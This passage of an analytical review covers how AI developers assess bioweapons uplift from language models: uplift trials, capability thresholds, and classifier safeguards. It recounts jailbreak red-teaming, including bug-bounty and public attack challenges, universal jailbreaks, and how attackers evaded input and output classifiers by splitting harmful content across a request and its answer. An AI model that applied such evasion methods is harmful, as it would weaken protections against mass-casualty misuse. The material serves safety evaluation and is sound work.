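A plan that scores 3 on both scales gets a 3, while one that scores 5 and 1 gets about 2.2. This scoring makes sense because an attack needs both parts to work.

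The internet-only teams averaged 3.52, and the teams with a model averaged 3.30. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No team wrote a plan that the experts rated satisfactory.

Refusals make this result harder to interpret. One model refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the internet. The other refused less often, and one team said it could easily get around the safeguards, yet the teams with this model had the lowest average, 2.96. Mouton and colleagues suggested that wrong answers, or the time people spent checking answers, might explain the low average. They did not test any model without guardrails, so nobody can tell how much the first model would have helped if it had answered.

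RAND ran three extra teams. Two knew little about biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last of 15, even with a model's help. The third was skilled at jailbreaking and got the highest score, 5.24, but experts did not discuss its plan as a group, a step that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. The researchers attributed the team's success mostly to careful reading of published research. A team's membership seemed to matter more than whether it had a model.

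OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published the same month, describes a larger trial. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. They worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Specialists scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4.

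The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. The students had the ordinary version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards.

GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively, and neither group saved time. OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift". The experts may have gained more because they knew more, or because their model never refused. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations because neither group used both versions of the model.

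### What a null result could show

When a study finds no significant difference, the model may give no help, or the study may be too small to detect the help it gives. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was only large enough to detect a change of about one point or more on the nine-point scale. Detecting a change of 0.22 points would have taken about ten times as many teams. Their published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better, so a dramatic improvement is unlikely but a useful one is still possible.

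OpenAI also acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI had made statistical significance needlessly hard to reach by using a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, for example, a result must reach 0.1% to count as significant. The correction helps researchers who run many tests avoid mistaking a chance result for a real effect. Marcus thought it was the wrong tool for a study with one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction.

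Marcus seems right about that, but some of his other evidence is weaker. On all five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it. Marcus compared this to five coins all landing tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so a few unusually good biologists in the GPT-4 group could have raised its results on every task. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, as did one of the 25 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in GPT-4's favor about 17% of the time.

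OpenAI raised a more basic problem with its own method. Standard statistical tests guard mainly against false alarms, but in a test for weapons risk, missing a real danger could do far more harm. The company also didn't know how large an increase in people's scores would be dangerous.

Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned against treating either trial as conclusive. Both measured plans or information, and nobody tried to make anything. OpenAI's scoring could also understate the model's help, because participants who missed an early step received no credit for later steps they got right.

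RAND's most reassuring result was perhaps that no team produced a workable plan. This is better evidence of inability than finding no significant difference. But the teams had limited time, and Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that team members might have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers. They wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

### The inability argument, premise by premise

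In their 2024 paper *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues break the inability argument into six premises:

1. A red team has worked out how people could use the model to cause a catastrophe if it had no restrictions.
2. The red team has designed substitute tasks, such that a model that fails them could not carry out those plans.
3. The model fails the tasks even after developers fine-tune it to do them.
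4. Fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
5. The model will remain unable to do the tasks for as long as it is in use, even if people modify it.
6. The red team is roughly as good as real attackers at finding ways to cause harm.

The choice of substitute tasks matters a great deal. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a set of bioweapons-related questions, which a model passes by answering more than half correctly. Such a test is easy to run, but models can quickly become capable enough to pass it. By May 2024, most of the models AISI tested were matching experts on its chemistry and biology questions. Developers who wanted to keep claiming that their models were incapable of helping to build a weapon would probably need harder tasks, closer to the practical work involved.

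The third and fourth premises are hard to establish because it is easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model may fail a test because the tester prompted it badly. Fine-tuning helps, but it can miss an ability if there are too few training examples or if the model would do the task differently from the way they demonstrate. Clymer and colleagues thought researchers did not yet understand these limits well. The early trials were even less thorough. RAND left the guardrails on and did no fine-tuning, and OpenAI removed refusals for its experts but gave GPT-4 no tools, such as web browsing.

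A model can also become more useful after its release without any change to its weights, because people find better ways to prompt it and connect it to other software. Clymer and colleagues therefore wanted developers to demonstrate a margin of safety, for instance by showing that the model also fails easier versions of the dangerous task. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 would have had a very wide margin. RAND could not say how wide the margin was in 2023, because it had not measured how far attack planning lay beyond the models' abilities, and it left open the possibility that it was "just beyond" them.

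All this evidence concerns one model. When the company trains a better one, it has to establish the third premise again, because the previous model's failures are weak evidence of what the new one can do. Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments as potentially strong and practical to make with existing methods, but gave them a weak rating for how well they would extend to more capable systems. They reasoned that an AI system able to automate half of a large economy's cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

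### If-then commitments

Capability thresholds prepare a company for the point when it can no longer argue that its models are incapable of causing a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* sketches this kind of inability argument for a 2024 system, based on similar "red lines" that the system must not be capable of crossing. By then, two companies had already written thresholds into their policies.

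The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (September 2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities. Even without safeguards, their weapons information was either no more useful than a search engine's or too unreliable to raise the risk significantly. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed early signs of being able to replicate autonomously.

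Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2 and thought other leading models probably belonged there too. The policy required refusal training at this level, but Anthropic did not rely on refusals working when it judged that Claude 2 posed no significant risk of catastrophe. It also warned of "a real risk that the next generation of models could qualify" for ASL-3. For any model that did, Anthropic committed to stronger protection of the weights, automated detection of misuse and maximum response times for jailbreaks. It would not release the model until thorough red-teaming found no risk of catastrophe, and it would pause training or delay release if it could not meet these requirements.

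The policy also addressed some ways around the threshold. A model counted as ASL-3 if extra work costing less than 1% of its total training cost would give it the dangerous ability. The comparison with existing sources excluded other companies' language models, so Anthropic could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.0.

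OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December, with four levels of risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Level | Help the model can give | What OpenAI may do if the model scores this with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | About as useful as textbooks and search engines | Release it |
| Medium | Meaningfully better help for existing experts creating a known threat | Release it |
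| High | Enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or meaningfully helps anyone with basic training to create a threat | Develop it further, but not release it |
| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, meaningfully helps anyone at all to create a known one, or completes the whole process without people | Neither |

OpenAI scores each model twice, once without safeguards and once with them, and the second score determines whether it may release the model. OpenAI (2025) later listed refusals among the safeguards that count. OpenAI could therefore still release a model that scored "high" without safeguards if it judged that the safeguards lowered the score to "medium". It would then be making the safeguards argument, and the decision would depend on how well it could measure its own guardrails.

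These levels also make the dispute over OpenAI's trial seem less important to the release of GPT-4. Even if Marcus was right that GPT-4 helped experts, better help for experts creating known threats is rated "medium", and OpenAI could release a model at that level without any guardrails.

The wording of both policies leaves a lot of room for judgement. OpenAI called its own thresholds speculative. They depend on whether help is "meaningfully" better, and a month later, at the end of its trial, the company called for research into what a meaningful increase would be. Anthropic's policy uses the word "substantially", which has the same problem. Each company wrote its own thresholds and would have to interpret them while it had a new model to sell.

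### Is hands-on skill the real barrier?

If information from a model adds little, something else must be holding attackers back. OpenAI thought they probably lacked access to a laboratory and the expertise to work in one, because bioterrorism remained rare even though its trial had found detailed instructions easier to find online than the company expected. Mouton and colleagues noted that only 36 of the 209,706 attacks recorded over about 50 years in the Global Terrorism Database involved a biological weapon, and that the median number of deaths was zero. They also cited the AI researcher Andrew Ng's remark that planning to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one.

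Researchers call this kind of skill tacit knowledge, meaning what people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. If lack of tacit knowledge is the main barrier to a mass-casualty attack, a weak guardrail does little harm, however good the instructions the model gives.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments relied too heavily on the idea that developing such weapons requires tacit knowledge, which may have created a false sense of security. They examine a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses. From these cases they identify what makes technical projects succeed, and argue that language models can put those elements into words. In their view, much of the supposedly tacit knowledge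 can be written down, and models released in 2024 could already guide a motivated user in developing biological weapons. They want tests that cover each element, but doubt that better tests alone would be enough.

They challenge the assumption more convincingly than they support the conclusion. The Norwegian case shows that one determined person managed difficult practical work, but not how many others failed. Making an explosive may also be a poor guide to working with viruses, and accurate instructions don't guarantee that a novice can follow them successfully.

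The rarity of attacks is also weak evidence for the other side. Attacks could be rare because nearly everyone who tries fails at the laboratory work, or because hardly anyone tries. In the second case, a model that made the practical work easier could still be dangerous to release, because the few past attempts would provide little evidence of how often an attacker with good guidance would succeed.

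RAND's and OpenAI's trials included no laboratory work, so they could not test whether the need for hands-on skill protected against misuse. Companies that relied on this protection in early 2024 were therefore assuming it existed. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory began assessing in July 2024 how well GPT-4o could help people with standard experimental tasks. Later trials tested novices more directly, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found large gains on biology tasks done entirely on a computer.

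## Evidence that models could help, 2025 to early 2026

Until early 2025, a company could support the inability argument by showing that experts outperformed its model on a hard biology test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that leading models now outperform experts on most such tests, so a test score alone can no longer rule out a serious risk. But it remained unclear whether a model that could answer an expert's questions could also help an amateur do laboratory work.

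### Outscoring the virologists

Both Anthropic and OpenAI came to use the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which appeared in 2025. The pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio created it with researchers at the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC, Chow (2025) reports in the Time article *New Lab Partner*. They consulted virologists to write very difficult practical questions, many with an image, about what to do when a laboratory procedure goes wrong. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer model, says the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. A high score therefore shows practical dual-use knowledge, but not that a model could guide someone through a weapons project from start to finish.

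*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for picking every true statement and no false ones. Expert virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues. They averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. According to METR, o3 outscored 94% of the virologists.

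All-or-nothing scoring makes the gap look larger than it would on an ordinary test. Suppose a question has k statements and someone judges each one correctly with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is:

qᵏ

If a question counts only when all five statements are judged correctly, someone who is right about each statement 74% of the time gets 22% of the questions, while someone who is right 85% of the time gets 44%. So o3's score, twice that of the experts, may reflect an advantage of about 11 percentage points per statement. The harsh scoring is still reasonable, since one bad judgement can ruin an experiment.

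The models had also improved quickly. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on the VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled over that period.

AISI found much the same with its own troubleshooting questions, which require a written answer. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates the first model to beat PhD-level experts to mid-2024. By December 2025 every leading model it tested beat them, and the best scores were almost 90% higher than the experts' scores, which averaged 44% on the biology questions. Models took longer to become good with images. AISI asked them about photographs like those a novice might take when stuck, and until mid-2025 their advice was far worse than a PhD student's. Then a model beat the experts on two of the three image tasks. This could matter a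 great deal to a novice, who may not know how to describe what has gone wrong but can photograph it.

AISI also tested whether leading models helped non-experts write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used the models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). RAND's teams had gained no measurable benefit from 2023 models.

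The institute's evidence from laboratories is weaker. It reports that in its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and heavier users were more likely to succeed. But the report gives no success rates and no comparison with novices who had only the internet. The model may not explain the heavier users' success, since keen or able people might both ask more questions and do better work. The models also still struggled to complete a DNA design task from start to finish.

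### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

These results made it hard to defend one premise of the inability argument, that the model fails tasks chosen to stand in for the dangerous work. Anthropic reached this point in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, which it released under its ASL-3 standard. By then, the standard's threshold for weapons was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use them.

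Anthropic applied stronger protections to Opus 4, including safety classifiers, as a precaution and without concluding that the model had this ability. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined whether the model needed the AI Safety Level 3 standard but could no longer rule it out. It left open the option of removing the protections if further testing showed that they were unnecessary.

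The Opus 4 system card describes two kinds of tests. "Rule-out" tests are meant to show that a model is safely below a threshold, and "rule-in" tests are meant to show that it has crossed it. Rule-in tests are much harder to run because they usually involve trials with people. If a model does too well on the rule-out tests but has not clearly passed the rule-in tests, it remains uncertain whether the model has crossed the threshold. Opus 4 was in that position, and Anthropic chose to treat it as if it had crossed.

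Its main evidence was a planning trial. Participants were split into groups of 8 to 10, and each had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Specialists at Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times the internet-only score. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures.

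Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the 2.8 limit to rely on. That judgment seems right given how small the groups were. If the ±13 points Anthropic reports for each average is the spread among about nine people, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from under 2 to over 3.5.

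The trial could cast doubt on the model's safety, but it could not have reached the upper line, Anthropic's own standard for significant added risk. The internet-only group averaged 25%, so even if everyone with Claude had written a perfect plan, the ratio would have been only 4. Anthropic's alternative test required a gain of 80 percentage points, and the largest possible gain was 75.

Other tests gave similar but inconclusive evidence. On two long virology tasks that the model carried out itself, Anthropic treated a score under 50% as reassuring and one over 80% as a sign that the model had reached ASL-3. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Deloitte's specialists spent three days questioning the model and found substantially greater risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers. The VCT added little evidence because Claude Sonnet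 3.7, an older model that Anthropic had released with weaker protections, had already beaten the experts on it.

Three weeks after the release, Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, questioned whether tests like these showed how much a model would help amateurs develop such a weapon. Anthropic shared some of these doubts. It called written planning trials a substantially weaker stand-in for real situations and did not know how much hands-on skill mattered compared with knowledge.

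In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot study of eight people doing fairly basic laboratory work. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that those with Claude did no better than those with only the internet, but that everyone did surprisingly well. The study was too small and its tasks too basic to settle much, though the participants' success is weak evidence against the idea that the need for hands-on skill is a barrier to novices.

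Ho and Berg's question matters more if one reads ASL-3 as a finding that Opus 4 was dangerous, which the evidence would not support. The evidence does support the narrower claim that Anthropic could no longer show the model was unable to help. The inability argument requires showing that the model cannot help.

### OpenAI and the "High" label

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classified as "high" for biological risk. In the system card, however, OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was taking a precautionary approach.

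OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent gave mixed results. On virology troubleshooting, it did no better than earlier models, though all beat the human average. That average was 40% because OpenAI used an easier version of the questions, with a single right answer. On repairing faulty versions of published laboratory instructions, ChatGPT agent did better than earlier models but worse than the typical PhD scientist, who scored 42%. On questions about tacit knowledge, all the models OpenAI tested beat 63%, the score that marked the top fifth of PhD experts, but none beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus.

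The model's clearest gain came from its ability to search. SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that depended on finding obscure publications. It answered four, while o3 averaged 1.5. OpenAI also asked seven outside experts to each spend three to five hours with a version that did not refuse. The experts thought it could substantially help people who already had laboratory experience, such as graduate students. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and some of the model's mistakes could have wasted months of work and thousands of dollars, even for a semi-experienced person.

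GPT-5 followed in August, and OpenAI treated its main reasoning version as High too. OpenAI again had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, and described it as still "on the cusp". It applied the label mainly to prepare the organisation for later updates, which might be more capable. SecureBio's tests found GPT-5 about as capable as o3. On the VCT, by then in its harder form, GPT-5 scored 41.4% and o3 42.0%.

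These results make the label look a little arbitrary, since OpenAI had released o3 without it. OpenAI argued in the card for ChatGPT agent that each recent improvement might seem minor alone, but that together they could push a model past the threshold. This is a good reason to act before any single test shows a jump. It also means that the label marks when OpenAI stopped being confident that its models were below the threshold, and is little guide to how much a model released just after that point differs from one released just before.

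From then on, both companies were relying on the safeguards argument for their strongest models, without having shown that the safeguards were necessary.

### Two studies of novices

In February 2026, two research groups published studies of what novices could do with models from mid-2025. In one study, the novices answered questions and wrote code at a computer, and in the other they worked in a real laboratory.

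| | Computer study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 57 | 153 |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks |
| Success with internet only | About 5% of answers correct | 6.6% completed the core tasks |
| Success with internet and models | Over 17% of answers correct | 5.2% completed the core tasks |

*LLM Novice Uplift*, the computer study, used eight sets of biology tasks, including the VCT. Participants with models could switch between several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4. The headline result is that they were 4.16 times more accurate than people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with models, or roughly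 three and a half times as high.

On the VCT, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices without them scored 5.1%, and experts scored 22.2%. Novices with models also beat experts on two of the other three task sets that had expert scores. The exception to the general pattern was one long virology task, on which people with models did no better than people without them. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, so the models may have helped on the other tasks largely by finding and summarizing that kind of information.

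The study also reports that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. Its abstract says that people reported "little difficulty", and the paper concludes that safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because the researchers mostly used automated tools to analyse what participants wrote, and someone who never mentions safeguards may never have encountered one. Many of the questions probably weren't meant to trigger a refusal, since the VCT deliberately excludes openly hazardous material. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-5, refusals were rare or absent on short questions like those in the VCT, but the version with safeguards refused every prompt on SecureBio's longer and more hazardous tasks.

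The 89.6% figure is better evidence for a different worry, that guardrails which block only dangerous-looking questions are too narrow. If practical virology knowledge is useful to an attacker even when no single question looks dangerous, these guardrails will let much of it through.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to two groups: 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants got a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions and nobody to ask for help. Three core tasks represented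 the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a type of virus biologists use to carry genes.

Four people with models and five without completed all three. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in the study, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is the best guess, but no benefit is quite possible, and a fivefold benefit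 is very unlikely.

The novices with models also tended to get further before they failed. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of them reached the step than novices without models. They also succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3% of those without models) and took about six days less on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

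### How both results can hold

The two studies measured help at different points. The computer study used written questions, so once a model gave the right answer, the novice only had to submit it. Models working alone often beat the novices using them. On one set of tasks, the best model scored 60.5% alone, while novices with models scored 42.2%. The computer study therefore largely measured the models' own knowledge, reduced somewhat because novices had to choose when to trust it. In the laboratory, a novice also had to know what to ask, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand.

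The trial's results only partly fit the usual view of tacit knowledge, which predicts that the hands-on part would cause most of the trouble. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half the novices without models still managed it, and having a model seems to have helped. Assembling DNA depended more on analysing sequences and choosing the right materials. This sounds like work for a computer, but the models often gave wrong answers. Novices with models ordered their first materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones.

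Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and reached a similar conclusion. The models had frequently given incorrect advice, so lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. This makes the trial less reassuring. A better chatbot might not help novices much if they failed only because they lacked hands-on skill, but if they failed partly because the chatbot was wrong, its mistakes were an accidental safeguard that weakens as accuracy improves.

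In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The cell-growing results partly support them. But more than nine in ten novices failed to complete the three core tasks in eight weeks, even in a laboratory equipped for them, which is still evidence of a substantial barrier.

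How participants used the models may also have mattered. About 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Yet participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, contrary to what AISI saw in its internal studies. More practice with chatbots might have changed the result, but the trial provides no direct evidence of this.

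Neither study followed a novice through a complete project. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so participants didn't have to obtain anything, combine the steps or avoid attention. Neither study tested whether models could help trained biologists in the laboratory, and METR notes that such trials would be much harder to run. The studies were also not good tests of guardrails, because the laboratory trial ran without classifiers and many of the computer study's questions probably contained little that would trigger safeguards. In terms of the earlier calculation, both were mainly attempts to measure uplift, U, and neither can show what share of real attackers, L, would get past a company's protections.

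Even a good measure of laboratory uplift would measure risk only indirectly. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters what it would mean if a future trial found that models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Most experts had expected a much larger effect than the actual trial found, and METR reports that several of them lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

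### Results that age quickly

The models tested in the trial were already old when it was published. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks before the laboratory work ended, and METR counted four launches of leading models during the trial.

Later models scored higher on the VCT than o3, which scored about 42% to 44%. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety tests, lists scores of 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's score is about two and a half times the experts'. In a virology planning trial, people helped by Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people helped by Opus 4.6. Anthropic has since released more models, including Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

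Scores like these had already proved a poor guide to what novices could do in a laboratory, so a score of 57% does not show that the trial would now come out differently. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues is more relevant. They found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice on the laboratory work than those from mid-2025, such as on the choice of DNA pieces and the method for joining them. At least one obstacle that held novices back in 2025 has therefore weakened, but another trial would be needed to find out how many more of them would now finish.

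Such trials are slow. The one at Active Site cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, while a company often has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR proposes running them about twice a year to check the results of quicker tests. Between trials, a company might sell a model for months without realizing how dangerous it is. METR considers this tolerable only if misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten the safeguards afterwards, as it can with a closed model. METR also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because the recent classifiers for weapons questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop.

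## Classifiers placed around the model, 2025 to early 2026

Once Anthropic could no longer show that Claude Opus 4 was unable to help a novice, its case for releasing the model depended on safeguards, and refusal training alone was too weak to support that case. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak when the company committed to its ASL-3 standard. In May 2025, many public universal jailbreaks still got past the refusals of most companies' models.

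In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that refusal training added little protection against determined testers. They ran a sample of attacks on several versions of one Claude model. A version with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, and refusal training lowered that only to about 14%. With a safety classifier checking each request, the rate fell to 2%, and with a second classifier checking the answers, it fell to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because many testers had reworded their questions so heavily that the answers were no longer much use.

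Wei and colleagues had identified two problems with refusals, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. A separate classifier avoids the first because it only produces a score and is not trained to do what the user asks. The second remains, because a classifier can still miss a harmful request that looks unlike anything in its training data.

### From written rules to a halted answer

Anthropic starts with a constitution, which here means a written list of the kinds of content that the classifiers should allow or block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers blocked too much unless the constitution spelled out the permitted categories as well as the forbidden ones.

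Anthropic next turns the rules into training examples. A non-refusing version of Claude writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Software then produces more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Anthropic also adds ordinary harmless material from contractors. Because the data is synthetic, the company can cover a new threat by editing the rules and generating more examples, without waiting for examples from real attackers.

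Anthropic then fine-tunes two language models on this data. The input classifier reads the whole request and can block it before Claude answers. The output classifier reads the answer while Claude is writing it. Users expect to see a chatbot's words as they appear, so the classifier can't wait for the end. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. If the estimate after token t is sₜ, the system stops the answer at the first token where:

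sₜ > threshold

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the estimates run 0.02, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.62. The answer stops at the fourth token, even if the fifth would have brought the estimate back down to 0.10. Training at first compares every sₜ with the label for the whole answer, harmful or harmless. Later it gradually switches to comparing the highest estimate so far with that label, because a single estimate above the threshold permanently ends the answer.

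The output classifier also addresses a weakness of shallow refusals. An attacker who gets Claude past the opening words of a refusal still has to get every later part of the answer past the classifier.

### Ten questions and 183 attackers

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to find security flaws. About 183 actively took part over two months. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to all ten. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

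Participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours on it, based on usage logs, with a 90% range from roughly 3,200 to 7,400, which is why the total is usually described as "over 3,000 hours". Of the 113 reports they submitted that Anthropic considered relevant, nine answered more than six of the ten questions and none answered all ten. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no participant answered more than six, even with all of that person's reports combined.

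A software error caused what seemed to be a universal jailbreak in one report. The system had been sending users up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. The classifier itself had worked, so testing it alone would have missed the problem.

Sharma and colleagues used the best participant's result to estimate what the classifiers might be worth against a long project. In a simplified version of their calculation, each step of the project needs one detailed answer, and an attacker gets each answer with probability 0.6. The chance of getting all N answers is:

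0.6ᴺ

For ten steps this is about 0.6%, and for twenty it is about 0.004%. They presented their estimate as an illustration, and it probably overstates how well the classifiers work. It treats the steps as independent, but a method that works on one question often works on the next. An attacker might also find some of the missing answers in a textbook.

The prototype's worse problem was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a version for chemical weapons that was cheaper to run, with a longer list of permitted content and adjusted thresholds. They tested it on 10,000 machine-generated attacks, of which 86% succeeded against Claude's own refusals alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers added.

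The new classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 real conversations. This increase, about 19 extra refusals, was not statistically significant, though refusals rose noticeably more for people asking about chemistry. Running the classifiers increased the computation needed for each answer by 23.7%.

Even a small error rate can produce many false positives, because real attackers are rare. If one conversation in a million (an invented figure) were a genuine attempt to get help with a weapon, a classifier that wrongly blocked 0.38% of the others would block about 3,800 harmless conversations for each genuine attempt.

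The best results also came from different systems. People tried for thousands of hours to break a prototype and failed, but it was too strict to use. The practical version had faced only automated attacks.

### What broke in public

In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons. Almost 14,000 people tried it, and the 339 who got past the first question spent a total of about 3,700 hours on it.

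For the first five days, no participant got the model to answer all eight questions. In the last two days, four did. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close, and it paid the four a total of $55,000. Each had needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50 hours.

The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. A novice with a real weapons project would have no grader and might have to find out in a laboratory whether an answer was right. The grader's feedback seems to have mattered a lot, since participants needed at least 40 rounds of it on the sixth question.

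The jailbroken answers were also less detailed than an unguarded model's. Averaged over the eight questions, they scored about 70% as high on Anthropic's checklists of technical details. But participants moved on as soon as they reached the passing score, so the gap partly reflects when they stopped. On one question, their answers scored slightly higher than the unguarded model's.

### The January 2026 redesign

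In further testing, Anthropic found a structural weakness in the original design. The input classifier checked only the request, and the output classifier checked only the answer. Attackers had learned to exploit this by getting answers that looked harmless alone but were plainly harmful when read with the requests that produced them.

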